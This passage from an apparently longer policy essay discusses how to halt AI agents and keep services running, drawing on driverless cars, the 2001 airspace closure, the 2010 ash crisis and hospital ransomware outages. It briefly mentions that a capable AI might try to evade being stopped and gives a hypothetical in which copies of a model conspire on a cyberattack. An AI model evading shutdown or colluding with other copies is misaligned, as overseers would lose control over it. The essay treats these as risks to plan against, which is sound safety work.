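Compensation has limits. The wholesaler may refuse a refund or may already have sent the goods, and nobody can unsend an email or take back a dose of medicine. Designers can reduce this problem by putting irreversible steps as late as possible. They can also give reservations an expiry time, so that abandoned ones lapse on their own.

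After a planned halt, the agent won't restart moments later to clean up, as it could after an ordinary crash. If the agent decides which compensating actions to take, the halt stops the clean-up along with the work. If engineers have revoked its credentials, it no longer has permission to request a refund. The list of completed steps must therefore be stored outside the agent, and conventional software or a clerk must be able to work through it with separate credentials.

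### When to stop gently and when to stop at once

In a soft stop, an agent takes on no new tasks, finishes its current step or reaches a checkpoint, cancels its scheduled jobs and then closes. In a hard stop, someone cuts it off immediately. Many computing systems combine the two. Kubernetes, which is widely used to run software across many servers, first sends a program a signal to close and by default kills it if it is still running 30 seconds later.

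A hard stop can leave a lot of unfinished work. Suppose that each of a million agents makes a payment every 100 seconds and then takes two seconds to record it. At any moment, about 2% of them have paid but not finished recording, so a hard stop leaves about 20,000 payments without a complete record. If sorting out each one takes £20 worth of a clerk's time, the clean-up costs £400,000. A soft stop that gives agents a few seconds to finish recording would avoid nearly all of this.

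The price of a soft stop is the harm that agents do while they finish. It is worthwhile when

harm per minute × minutes allowed < clean-up cost avoided

If the faulty agents cause £50,000 of harm a minute, a soft stop that avoids the whole £400,000 is worthwhile if it takes up to eight minutes. At £5 million a minute, it has to take less than five seconds. A soft stop is right for a faulty update that makes agents choose slightly expensive suppliers, but an update that makes them pay the wrong people requires a hard stop, because finishing the current step means sending another wrong payment.

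Criminal misuse usually calls for a hard stop too, because a soft stop gives the criminals warning and time. A soft stop also fails if the agent's program doesn't respond to it. According to Axios, researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a highly capable AI system that tried to evade them.

Engineers can often combine an immediate stop with a gradual one in the same agent. They might immediately revoke its permission to make payments, then give it ten minutes to finish its other tasks and list what remains. A provider could do something similar by throttling a model, which means limiting how much work it accepts. Throttling also keeps some capacity for the most urgent users, if the provider can identify them.

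### Driverless cars and the limits of "off"

A driverless car that loses its software at 60 miles an hour is more dangerous than one that keeps driving badly for another minute. Engineers therefore design the car to reach a "minimal risk condition". SAE International, which sets vehicle standards, defines this as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. Stopping in the lane may be enough on a quiet street, but on a motorway the car should preferably reach the hard shoulder. Aircraft in flight take even longer to stop safely because controllers have to land them first.

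Even moving to a safe place can cause harm. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally the right response to a collision, but the software had misclassified this one.

A state that is safe for one car may not be safe for a whole fleet. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing and added to the traffic jams. Waymo said a few days later that its cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent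 requests to Waymo's staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The blackout produced so many requests at once that the replies came late, and the cars waited in the road.

In a hypothetical example, 20 staff who each take 30 seconds to answer a request can handle 40 requests a minute. That might be enough on a normal day, but if 500 cars send requests at the same moment, the last one waits in the queue for more than 12 minutes. Any company whose agents pause for human approval could have the same problem in a halt, and its staff would have to decide in advance which requests to answer first.

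Waymo ended the disruption with a soft stop. It suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in groups so that they would not block the streets again. Service resumed the next day. Cutting off all the cars at once would have left them wherever they were.

In 2026 Waymo twice took a narrower measure and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The second pause came in November, after several of its cars entered a stretch of freeway closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company then stopped freeway rides in the rest of the country. Its cars continued to carry passengers on city streets, according to Fortune.

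A deployer can limit an AI agent in the same way, by removing only the tasks in which it has failed. This keeps part of the service running and leaves less unfinished work, but it is safe only if the fault is confined to the tasks removed. Waymo could separate freeways from city streets on a map, but a hospital whose agent had ordered the wrong drugs would have more trouble deciding whether it could still trust the agent to order other supplies, such as gloves.

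## How airspace was closed and reopened in 2001 and 2010

On 11 September 2001 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, cleared the airspace over the mainland in about two and a half hours. Airlines resumed ordinary flights two days later, but Washington's Reagan airport didn't return to full capacity until the following April. Steve Brown, who headed air traffic services at the FAA, recalls in AIN's *Thinking on the fly* (2026) that closing the system was easy compared with working out how to reopen it. European regulators had the same difficulty in April 2010, when volcanic ash drifted over the continent, because they had a rule for closing airspace but no agreed test for reopening it.

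### How controllers emptied the sky

Hijackers flew a second airliner into the World Trade Center at 9:03 am. According to the FAA's chronology, the halt began with regional managers at 9:04, when the control centre for the Boston region stopped departures from airports in its area. At 9:06 the FAA held flights bound for New York's airspace at airports across the Northeast, and at 9:08 it extended the hold to airports nationwide. At 9:25 it ordered a national ground stop, which banned every civilian take-off in the country. A third airliner hit the Pentagon at 9:37, and by 9:45 the FAA had ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport.

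Ben Sliney, who gave the order to land, was on his first day as national operations manager at the FAA's Command Center in Virginia. The 9/11 Commission found that a manager at the Command Center had asked headquarters whether it wanted a national ground stop, and that the Command Center ordered one while executives were still discussing the question.

In testimony to the 9/11 Commission (2004), Sliney called the national stop a natural extension of the regional stops already in place. Monte Belger, then the FAA's acting deputy head, agreed that Sliney had needed no permission, because the Command Center ordered smaller ground stops every day. The manager of the New York centre had also closed Northeastern airspace without consulting superiors, according to ABC News' *Watching Sept. 11 on a Flight Screen*. Staff who routinely stopped traffic for storms already had the method and authority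 to stop it on a much larger scale.

About 4,500 aircraft landed without an accident, at an average of 30 a minute. Although the system was closely monitored, accounts differ on when the operation ended and how many aircraft it involved. The FAA gives the end time as 12:15 pm, and *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021), an account based on government archives, gives it as 12:16. The trade publication AIN (2007) reported that flights were still landing on the mainland at 2:07 pm. It also found three official or early estimates of the number of aircraft, ranging from 4,300 to 4,873.

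### What made it possible, and what it missed

Airliners carry transponders, devices that transmit an identifying code, and controllers follow these signals on radar. Each aircraft also had a trained pilot on board who could talk to a controller by radio and choose a safe way down. There were plenty of places to land: 460 airports with control towers and more than 15,000 without, according to AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was 'Organized Mayhem'* (2001). The FAA was also lucky. According to Time's *The Day the FAA Stopped the World*, the weather was clear in the Northeast, Tuesday was one of the two quietest travel days of the week, and most big airlines had already cut flights because of a weak economy.

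Tracking failed for the aircraft that mattered most because hijackers turned off the transponders on three of the four airliners they seized. Controllers can look for plain radar echoes when there is no transponder signal, but these don't show an aircraft's identity or height, and the regional centres didn't usually display them. One of the three, American Airlines Flight 77, flew towards Washington for 36 minutes without anyone noticing it, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Improvising a Homeland Defense*. Meanwhile, a mistaken report that American Airlines Flight 11 was still flying led the air force to send fighters after it more than half an hour after it had crashed.

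All four hijacked aircraft had crashed by 10:03, the last after its passengers fought back, so the order to land stopped none of the known attackers. The order was still reasonable, because officials believed many more hijackers could be in the air and could not rule it out. But an order to halt works only on people who obey it. This was an adversarial incident, in the terms used earlier, and the controllers' tools were built for cooperative pilots.

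### The plan in the archive

The government already had a protocol for closing the airspace, although Brown remembers having none. It was called Security Control of Air Traffic and Air Navigation Aids, or SCATANA, and the armed forces and the FAA had drawn it up during the Cold War in case of an attack by foreign bombers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Plan for the Security Control of Air Traffic and Air Navigation Aids* (1976), a military commander would direct the FAA's regional centres to ground, divert or restrict aircraft. An eight-level priority list determined who could still fly, and the commander could also have radio navigation beacons switched off. The plan called for periodic tests and a review at least every two years.

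According to AIN, the officials in charge in 2001 were probably unaware that the SCATANA plan existed, and the FAA retrieved it from its archives afterwards. The steps they improvised closely resembled the plan's procedures. Following the plan probably would not have saved time, because it relied on the military to start the halt, and the commanders who would have had to give the order knew less than the controllers who acted first. The air force never had more than nine minutes' warning of a hijacked aircraft that day.

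In 2006 the Department of Defense replaced SCATANA with a new plan, now in the online code of federal regulations as eCFR's *Plan for the Emergency Security Control of Air Traffic (ESCAT)* (2006). Each regional centre must keep a plan for landing or diverting all its aircraft quickly and review it every year. The agencies must also test the whole arrangement at least once a year. They may introduce restrictions in phases, and the rule leaves the timing and scope of ending them to the judgement of military commanders.

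A written plan doesn't guarantee that people know their own authority. Sliney told the commission about an incident in 2004, when he was managing air traffic around New York. An unidentified aircraft was approaching the city, and the military asked whether he was requesting fighters. He wasn't sure he was allowed to request them. By the time he had an answer several minutes later, the aircraft, which turned out to be on a photography flight, had passed Manhattan.

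### The burden on Canada

Hundreds of airliners were over the Atlantic and Pacific, bound for the United States, when it closed its airspace in 2001. Transport Canada's *Four Days in September* records that the department sent 270 flights that were over the Atlantic back to Europe and directed another 224 flights, carrying more than 33,000 passengers, to land at Canadian airports. Many of these had flown too far to return on their remaining fuel.

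Canadians called the reception of diverted flights Operation Yellow Ribbon. Gander, a town of about 10,000 people in Newfoundland, took in 38 large jets and nearly 7,000 passengers, according to Tyndall Air Force Base. Vancouver International Airport received 34 flights with about 8,500 passengers, and its staff struggled to find room for both the aircraft and the people, according to Daily Hive's *Vancouver International Airport's own 'Come From Away'*. Residents of Gander and other towns housed the passengers. Transport Canada's staff worked around the clock for four days on new security rules so that flights could safely resume.

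Brown attributes the cooperation to years of joint work and international agreements, which had made the two countries' control systems largely compatible. Canada was also willing to accept aircraft that might have had hijackers on board. An official in Washington weighing the closure of American airspace would have missed much of the burden, because it fell on Canada. An AI halt could shift work across borders in a similar way. If the United States suspended a popular model, programs with a list of substitutes might send their requests to a provider in Europe or Asia, making the service slow or unavailable for that provider's own customers.

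### The return, one class of flight at a time

By the next morning Brown was arguing for a restart in stages. He had to persuade the National Security Council, the FBI, the CIA and the Department of Defense, which he recalls took many presentations. His first proposals included flights carrying organs for transplant and flights taking women in the last months of pregnancy from remote Alaskan villages to clinics. These patients could not wait, and the aircraft were of little use to a terrorist.

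The main steps, from the FAA's chronology and a day-by-day log by AIN (2007), were these:

| Date | What could fly |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2001 | Emergency medical, military and police flights, each with its own clearance |
| 12 September | Diverted airliners with their original passengers; empty flights to move aircraft and crews |
| 13 September | US airlines and charter companies, from approved airports |
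| 14 September | Private aircraft on instrument flight plans, except near New York and Washington |
| 19 September | Most private aircraft navigating by sight, away from the busiest airports |
| 4 October | Six airlines from Reagan airport, to eight cities |
| 13 February 2002 | Private aircraft at three small airports near Washington |
| By 15 April 2002 | Reagan airport at its full former capacity |

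Emergency flights on the first day needed their own transponder codes. To get one, the operator had to supply the flight's route and purpose, and the name and social security number of everyone on board. Officials exempted only people they could identify, as with the approved list for Mythos 5.

Ordinary flights could not resume at an airport until it met new security conditions. Staff had to search the aircraft and the terminal before letting passengers in. Airlines had to stop checking in luggage at the kerb or away from the airport, only people with tickets could pass the screening point, and guards had to watch vehicles near the terminal more closely. The airport then reported to the local FAA manager that it had complied. On 13 September the Command Center published a list of 52 approved airports, and within three hours the list had grown to at least 200.

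Approval could move this fast because the conditions were simple and easy to see. Meeting them did not show that the danger had passed. Brown says that officials could not tell whether more attackers were waiting, so they relied on better safeguards when they reopened the airspace. This kind of check also could not detect some weaknesses. In October, FAA audits at 13 airports found that a company supplying security screeners had broken the rules on checking its employees' backgrounds.

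Officials twice had to withdraw permission to fly in the first week. On 13 September Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta allowed private flying to resume, then reversed this at about 11 am because the FBI and the CIA objected. Crop-dusting aircraft, which can spray chemicals over a wide area, lost their permission on 16 September. Because each class of flight had its own permission, airliners could keep flying while officials corrected these mistakes.

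The order in which flights resumed was partly political. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) lobbied effectively for private pilots, and its president asked Mineta not to keep them grounded while the airlines flew. AOPA sent a policy specialist to FAA headquarters and says it was the only group representing private aviation to get in. Private flying still resumed after the airlines did, and far later near Washington. Some of the temporary limits became permanent, according to Flying's *25 Years Later*.

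Airlines couldn't resume normal services as soon as they were allowed to fly, because their aircraft and crews were still wherever they had landed on 11 September. They first had to fly empty aircraft across the country and send fresh crews to Canada. By 4:30 pm on 13 September, only 250 commercial aircraft were in the air. FlightGlobal reported at the time that foreign airlines waited longer because the FAA barred them until they too had shown that they met the new rules. After an AI halt, half-finished work causes a delay similar to the one caused by displaced aircraft and crews.

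On 15 September Continental Airlines announced that it would cut its schedule by 20% and lay off as many as 12,000 people, a fifth of its staff. It blamed the closure, although many passengers were also afraid to fly. A week later Congress gave the airlines $5 billion in compensation and offered them up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. Brown adds that factories began to run short of parts within a few days, which is one reason pressure to restart grew so quickly. The stop had taken a morning, but many FAA staff then worked 14 to 16 hours a day, seven days a week, for 45 days on the reopening and the new security rules, according to another FAA account.

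### The ash closure of April 2010

The Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull began to send ash into the path of European air traffic on 14 April 2010. The Institution of Mechanical Engineers' *Volcanic ash* explains that ash melts in the heat of a jet engine and sticks to its parts. In 1982 ash from an Indonesian volcano stopped all four engines of a British Airways jumbo jet, but the crew restarted them and landed.

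Before 2010 the worldwide guidance was to "avoid, avoid, avoid" ash at any concentration, according to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *A history of ash and aviation*. This worked as long as pilots could fly around the cloud. In 2010 the jet stream spread ash over almost all of Europe, and authorities in more than 20 countries closed some 300 airports. When the disruption peaked on 17 and 18 April, traffic was 79% below its usual 28,000 flights a day, according to FlightGlobal. The Flight Safety Foundation counts about 100,000 cancelled flights and up to 10 million stranded passengers before the airspace began to reopen on 20 April.

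In most accounts, the 2010 closure lasted about six days, but *Five years on from the Ash Cloud Crisis, what's changed?* (2015), from NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, gives eight. Estimates of the airlines' losses range from $1.7 billion (FlightGlobal) to $2.2 billion (Oxford Economics).

The rule was zero tolerance for ash, so nobody had needed to know how much an engine could withstand, and regulators had no figure to use when they wanted to reopen airspace. Airlines had done little to find one. Wings' *The volcanic disruption* quotes a complaint that only Qantas regularly took part in meetings on ash, while a handful of other airlines came occasionally. Each country also controlled its own airspace, and five days passed before Europe's transport ministers held a joint discussion.

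Regulators, weather forecasters, airlines and engine makers then worked out an ash limit within days. On 19 April European authorities agreed to shrink the closed area to the zones with the densest ash. Britain's regulator and the engine makers set the limit at 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air, according to the Institution of Mechanical Engineers (2010), and later raised it to 4.

Britain still uses both figures, as the CAA's *Managing ash in UK airspace* shows. Engine makers suggest that short flights in concentrations up to 2 milligrams should not significantly reduce safety margins. Between 2 and 4 milligrams, an airline may fly only if the regulator has accepted its safety case, a documented argument that it can operate safely in those conditions. Concentrations of 4 milligrams or more count as high contamination.

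### Sound science or commercial force

Many airlines thought that the authorities had exaggerated the danger and paid too little attention to the cost of closing airspace, according to Airport Technology. On this view, the new limit corrected a mistake that regulators could have fixed days earlier. Others suspected that regulators had acted for financial reasons. On a pilots' forum on 21 April, an anonymous contributor, Phalken (2010), compared passengers to guinea pigs in an experiment on behalf of airline profits, and asked where to find the test-flight data and manufacturers' analysis that the regulator had cited. An anonymous post is not evidence of anyone's motives, but the question about the data was fair.

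Later research supports the decision to close the airspace. In 2011, the geochemist Sigurdur Gislason and colleagues reported that ash particles from the first days of the eruption were unusually sharp and abrasive, and concluded that the fears for aircraft were well founded. Their work doesn't show how much of this ash an engine can take, so it can't settle whether 2 milligrams was the right limit.

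Commercial pressure almost certainly explains the timing of the limit. Engines could tolerate no more ash on 20 April than on 15 April, but by then airlines had lost well over $1 billion, and the people who could set a limit had a strong reason to commit to one. The limit could still have been right. The engine makers had their own reputations at stake, and regulators have kept the figure since, although their keeping it is weak evidence because airlines still prefer to fly around ash. The greater mistake was to put off the question until each day of study cost the airlines about $280 million. If the limit had existed beforehand, regulators could have kept part of the sky open from the start, and the public would have had less reason to suspect a deal.

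Ash disrupted flights again in May, when Spain closed seven airports on one day. The disruption was much smaller than in April. The new limits probably helped, but so did differences in the wind and the eruption.

### What carries over to AI agents

Controllers in 2001 could see on a screen that the sky was empty, but no one keeps a common register of AI agents, and agents have no equivalent of the transponders that aircraft must carry. An agent can also keep working for as long as someone pays for the computing, whereas a flight ends within hours because the fuel runs out. Most agents have nobody watching them at the moment of the halt, while an aircraft has a pilot on board who can take over if the instructions are unclear.

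An AI halt would also involve far more agents than there were aircraft in 2001. When American 77 disappeared, the controller responsible for it was handling 14 other aircraft. At the same ratio of 15 per person, guiding a million agents to a safe stop would take about 67,000 people, so software has to do most of that work. However, a provider can cut off a million agents in one action, whereas each aircraft needed a runway. The stop may therefore be quicker than it was in 2001, at least for agents whose safe state is "off".

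Some lessons from aviation apply well to AI. A provider's duty staff could have standing authority to stop a model, and could use that authority often enough on small faults that a large halt would feel familiar. Officials could rank uses of AI in advance by danger and urgency, as Brown did with the transplant flights. Regulators and developers could agree on how much residual risk is acceptable before a halt forces them to, although ash is easier to measure than the chance that a model will misbehave.

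Approving each site before it reopens would be harder to copy for AI systems. The FAA cleared some 200 airports in an afternoon because it already had a manager responsible for each one, who knew it and could inspect it. A popular model may have tens of thousands of deployers, and no regulator has staff at more than a few of them. Most deployers would have to certify themselves, and an official reading their forms would be even less likely than the FAA to notice a fault like the missing background checks.

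## How services keep going while AI is off

Airlines could stop flying for two days in 2001, but a hospital has to keep treating patients while its AI is off. All three kinds of fallback need some preparation.

| Fallback | What has to be ready | Where it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Older or weaker model | Spare computing capacity; instructions and tools already tested on that model; permission to give it the same data | Long or difficult tasks; flaws it shares with the halted model |
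| Conventional software | Up-to-date rules; a working connection to the data | Unusual cases that no rule covers |
| People | Enough staff who know the work; their own logins; a list of what is outstanding | High volumes; skills they no longer practise |

Most services will need a combination of fixed rules and manual work. The hospital's supply agent places about 300 orders a night. A clerk who spends five minutes on each would need 25 hours. If a fixed reordering rule can handle 80% of the orders, 60 remain, and the clerk can finish those in five hours. Someone has to maintain the rule, though, because a rule written before the hospital opened a new ward won't order anything for that ward.

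### Switching to an older model

Under a policy called safe fallback, regulators would require AI providers to plan how to move each important use from a dangerous model to a weaker but more trustworthy system, much as hospitals must have backup power. In a hypothetical example from 2024, before GPT-5 existed, a company uses GPT-5 to watch its network for intruders, and OpenAI receives credible reports that copies of GPT-5 are conspiring to launch a cyberattack. The two companies then follow a plan they have already agreed on and tested. OpenAI notifies the customers who use the model for security and immediately sends their requests to GPT-4, rewriting the prompts to suit that model. It also makes its jailbreak alarms more sensitive, while the customer puts human security experts on call. GPT-5 returns once engineers have understood the threat and fixed the problem.

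In June 2026, Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 in its own apps but left customers to change their own programs. A full safe fallback would have covered those programs too.

An older model may have the same flaw as the halted model it replaces, since the same company probably trained both with similar methods and data. If officials halted the new model because they fear what it can do, a weaker one is almost certainly safer. But if they halted it because outsiders found a way to steer it, the older model may be just as easy to steer, or easier. A model from another company is then a better choice, although some jailbreaks work on several companies' models.

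An older model may also fail at jobs designed for its successor, especially long ones. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task 61% of the time. At 95% per step, a model completes it only 8% of the time. A deployer could still use the weaker model for shorter tasks if it has enough staff to check each result.

The third problem is capacity, because everyone switches at once. If four providers of equal size each run at 80% of capacity and one stops, the other three can absorb about 75% of its work. If there are only two providers, the other can absorb 25%. The problem is smaller for a provider that halts just one model, since it can load an older model onto the same machines, unless the order requires those to be switched off too.

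### When hospitals go back to paper

Hospitals have more experience than most organisations of losing their computers without warning, because criminals attack them with ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays. Staff then follow downtime procedures, such as writing on paper charts, postponing operations and sending ambulances elsewhere. These procedures aren't always enough. During a 2022 attack on a large American hospital chain, emergency nurses at one hospital reportedly rang 911 because they had more patients than they could look after.

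*Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, compares 163 American hospitals hit by 74 ransomware attacks between 2016 and 2021 with others elsewhere in the same state. According to the published version, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), the attacked hospitals treated 17–24% fewer patients in the first week, and patient numbers recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34–38%.

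An AI halt today would probably do much less harm than a ransomware attack. Ransomware can take away patient records, scans and laboratory results, whereas a halt would remove only the AI that helps staff to use them. The damage from ransomware also varies a lot between attacks. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that British hospitals infected in 2017 admitted about 6% fewer patients a day.

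An AI halt could be worse than a cyberattack on a few hospitals in one respect, because neighbouring hospitals may have lost the same model and have no capacity to spare. McGlave and colleagues found that after cyberattacks, nearby hospitals took in most of the displaced patients, with no rise in deaths among their own admissions. But when an attack disabled four hospitals for a month in 2021, two neighbouring emergency departments had more patients and longer waits, according to the American Hospital Association (2023).

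In *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026) collected 316 kinds of harm from 59 published studies and from posts on Reddit, and two groups of patients stood out. The first was people with strokes, cardiac arrests or major injuries, for whom a delay of minutes or hours can decide the outcome. The second was people who depend on digital services and can deteriorate quickly without them, such as those with cancer or diabetes. Some of the failures would have been hard to predict, including electronic door locks that kept staff from reaching patients. The review counts reports of harm, so it can't show how common each kind is.

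### Whether people can still do the work

Paper procedures depend on staff remembering how to work without AI. The most discussed evidence that they may not comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without it in the three months after.

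If lost skill explains the whole difference, doctors working through a halt would miss adenomas in about six of every 100 patients. But the study was observational, and Poland suspended its screening programme at the same time. The centres therefore took more patients off their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London argued in comments republished by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the extra workload could explain the fall in detection. The researchers also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

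The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by a fifth. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that this fall was not statistically significant, but the study may have been too small to confirm it. A stronger objection is that the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the colonoscopies they did with AI, a lower share than before AI was introduced. Lost skill alone doesn't easily explain that, so the patients or the workload probably played some part.

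A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before that period, 26.7% during it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, and the difference between before and after was not statistically significant.

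The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. The first days of a halt would be more like the Polish situation, so a hospital might plan for extra mistakes in the first week. In letters responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that doctors regularly work with the AI switched off, and that their performance with and without it be measured separately. A hospital would then know before a halt how well its doctors work without AI.

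Experiments in other kinds of work have also had mixed results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems, let some of them use an AI assistant, and then removed it without warning. In their better-controlled experiment, people who had used AI solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone. Most of the decline was among people who had asked the AI for answers; those who had asked for hints did about as well as the people without AI. But *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), another randomised experiment, found no harm in a follow-up exercise without AI, and less educated participants who had been given AI beforehand did modestly better in it.

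Such sessions are short (about 15 minutes in Liu and colleagues' experiments), so they reveal little about a clerk who has relied on an agent for two years. Real interruptions are better evidence. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) found that when customer-support staff lost their AI assistant during outages, they still worked faster than they had before getting it, so they seem to have learned from it. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, Kreitmeir and Raschky examined the output of 36,000 users of the coding site GitHub. Experienced programmers' overall productivity did not change, though they were slightly slower at simple tasks such as debugging, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). However, few programmers depended heavily on AI in 2023.

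Longer reliance looks more dangerous. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes accountants who had used automated software that didn't use AI for more than a decade and, when it was taken away, had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The article also covers a trial by Anthropic researchers in which 52 software engineers did an unfamiliar coding task. Those with an AI assistant then scored 50% on a quiz about it, against 67% for the others. Failing to learn a skill, as the engineers with the assistant did, may be a bigger problem for a fallback than forgetting one. A hospital can give an experienced clerk a refresher course, but a clerk hired after the hospital adopted the agent may never have ordered supplies by hand.

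### How long the backlog lasts

A fallback that is slower than the AI leaves a queue. Let a be the number of cases that arrive each hour, f the number the fallback can handle, T the length of the halt in hours, and m the number the service can handle each hour after the restart. Then

backlog = (a − f) × T

hours to clear it = backlog / (m − a)

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 cases an hour and its fallback can handle 6,000. An 18-hour halt leaves a backlog of 72,000 cases. If the office can process 11,000 an hour after the restart, it can clear only 1,000 old cases an hour while keeping up with new ones. Clearing the backlog therefore takes another 72 hours, and the service returns to normal 90 hours after the halt began.

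| Change to the example | Backlog at restart | Hours to clear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72,000 | 72 |
| Fallback handles 8,000 an hour | 36,000 | 36 |
| Halt lasts 9 hours | 36,000 | 36 |
| Fallback staff stay on and add 2,000 an hour after the restart | 72,000 | 24 |
| AI returns with capacity for only 10,000 an hour | 72,000 | Never |

Keeping the fallback staff at work after the restart is the most effective of these changes, and perhaps the easiest to forget once the AI is back. A 5% rise in arrivals after the restart, to 10,500 an hour, doubles the time needed to clear the backlog from 72 hours to 144.

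Demand is likely to rise when AI services return, because people put work off while they are unavailable. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten heavy chatbot users in South Korea were asked to work without chatbots for four days. They worked more slowly and accepted lower standards, and some postponed tasks until the study was over. They knew when the study would end, but people in a real halt may not know when service will return. Ten volunteers are also too few to show how common these responses are.

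Mistakes also add to the queue. The fallback handles 108,000 cases during the 18 hours. If 5% of them have to be redone, the office has 5,400 more cases and needs another 5.4 hours to clear them.

### Which work comes first

If the office handles cases in order of arrival, the longest wait is about 7 hours, even with a 72-hour backlog. That wait is acceptable for a change of address but not for a family with no money for food.

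Triage means sorting cases by urgency and using scarce capacity for the most urgent first. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 cases each hour are urgent. The fallback can handle all of them with almost no wait and still deal with 4,000 others. The longest wait for a non-urgent case rises from about 7 hours to 9. Triage works only if someone can recognise an urgent case quickly. If the halted AI sorted the cases, the office needs a simple substitute, such as a question on the form.

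The order of cases should depend on how long each one takes as well as how urgent it is. Suppose a clerk can spend an hour on either one case that costs £300 for every hour of delay or ten quick cases that cost £50 an hour each. The ten quick cases should come first, because together their delay costs £500 an hour. The usual rule is to divide the harm per hour of delay by the time a case takes, and to start with the highest result.

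How long an organisation can manage without a whole function likewise depends mostly on what it has in reserve and when the next deadline falls. The times below are illustrative.

| Function | Tolerable time without it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting strokes on brain scans | Minutes | The patient's brain is being damaged during the wait |
| Approving card payments | Up to a few hours | Some customers have cash |
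| Ordering saline | Two days | The hospital has stock |
| Running the payroll | Weeks, or hours just before payday | Staff need the money on a fixed date |
| Drafting next year's budget | Weeks | Little else depends on the draft yet |

A fixed ranking of services can be wrong on the day of the halt. Payroll moves from near the bottom to near the top within a month, and saline moves up whenever a delivery is late. Dependencies can also change the order. If the pharmacy can't release drugs until an agent has checked the stock, the stock check has to be restored as quickly as the drug supply. The dependency inventory should show such links.

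Planners should use the ranking to decide where the best fallbacks go. Functions that can tolerate only minutes without AI need a substitute that is already running, because nobody can call in staff or test a new model that fast. For functions that can tolerate days, a trained clerk and a printed procedure may be enough. Those that can tolerate weeks may need no fallback, as long as someone tracks how much time is left.

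### What businesses were told, and what the law requires

In response to the June suspension, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) to find every direct and indirect connection to the suspended models, then disable or reroute it. It also advised them to check that no supplier was still sending requests to those models on their behalf, and to record when access stopped and which substitute they used.

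The firm warned companies to review a substitute before switching to it, because their contracts, data-handling rules or industry regulations might forbid it or require new tests. A bank that starts this review after the halt has begun could lose days while a working substitute goes unused. The bank therefore needs to do the review before a halt and repeat it whenever the substitute changes.

When the AI Kill Switch Act appeared in July, TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) pointed out that a shutdown would threaten a company's operations unless it could switch immediately to a backup model. Switching models is only one of the three fallbacks, and it helps little if a halt reaches every comparable model. Companies would then need the other two, conventional software and people.

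Essential services already have to prepare for computer failures in general. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year and to plan how they would leave a supplier that supports a critical function. The NIS2 directive requires hospitals and energy companies to take measures including backups and crisis management. British banks and insurers must be able to keep disruption to their important services within limits they have set themselves. In the United States, hospitals that treat Medicare patients need emergency power and an emergency plan, and health privacy rules require them to back up patient data.

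These rules would help in a halt, but they do not specifically require organizations to have a substitute for an AI model or to keep staff who can work without one. An American hospital could have a generator, a copy of its records and a tested flood plan, but no staff who know how to order saline without AI.

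## How to decide that a restart is safe

A restart criterion is a condition that a halted system must meet before it runs again. Pressure to switch the AI back on grows with the backlog, so a criterion is most likely to hold if it was written down before the halt. Aviation and nuclear regulators have long experience with such criteria, some of it from equipment that went back into service too early.

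### Four questions about a halted agent

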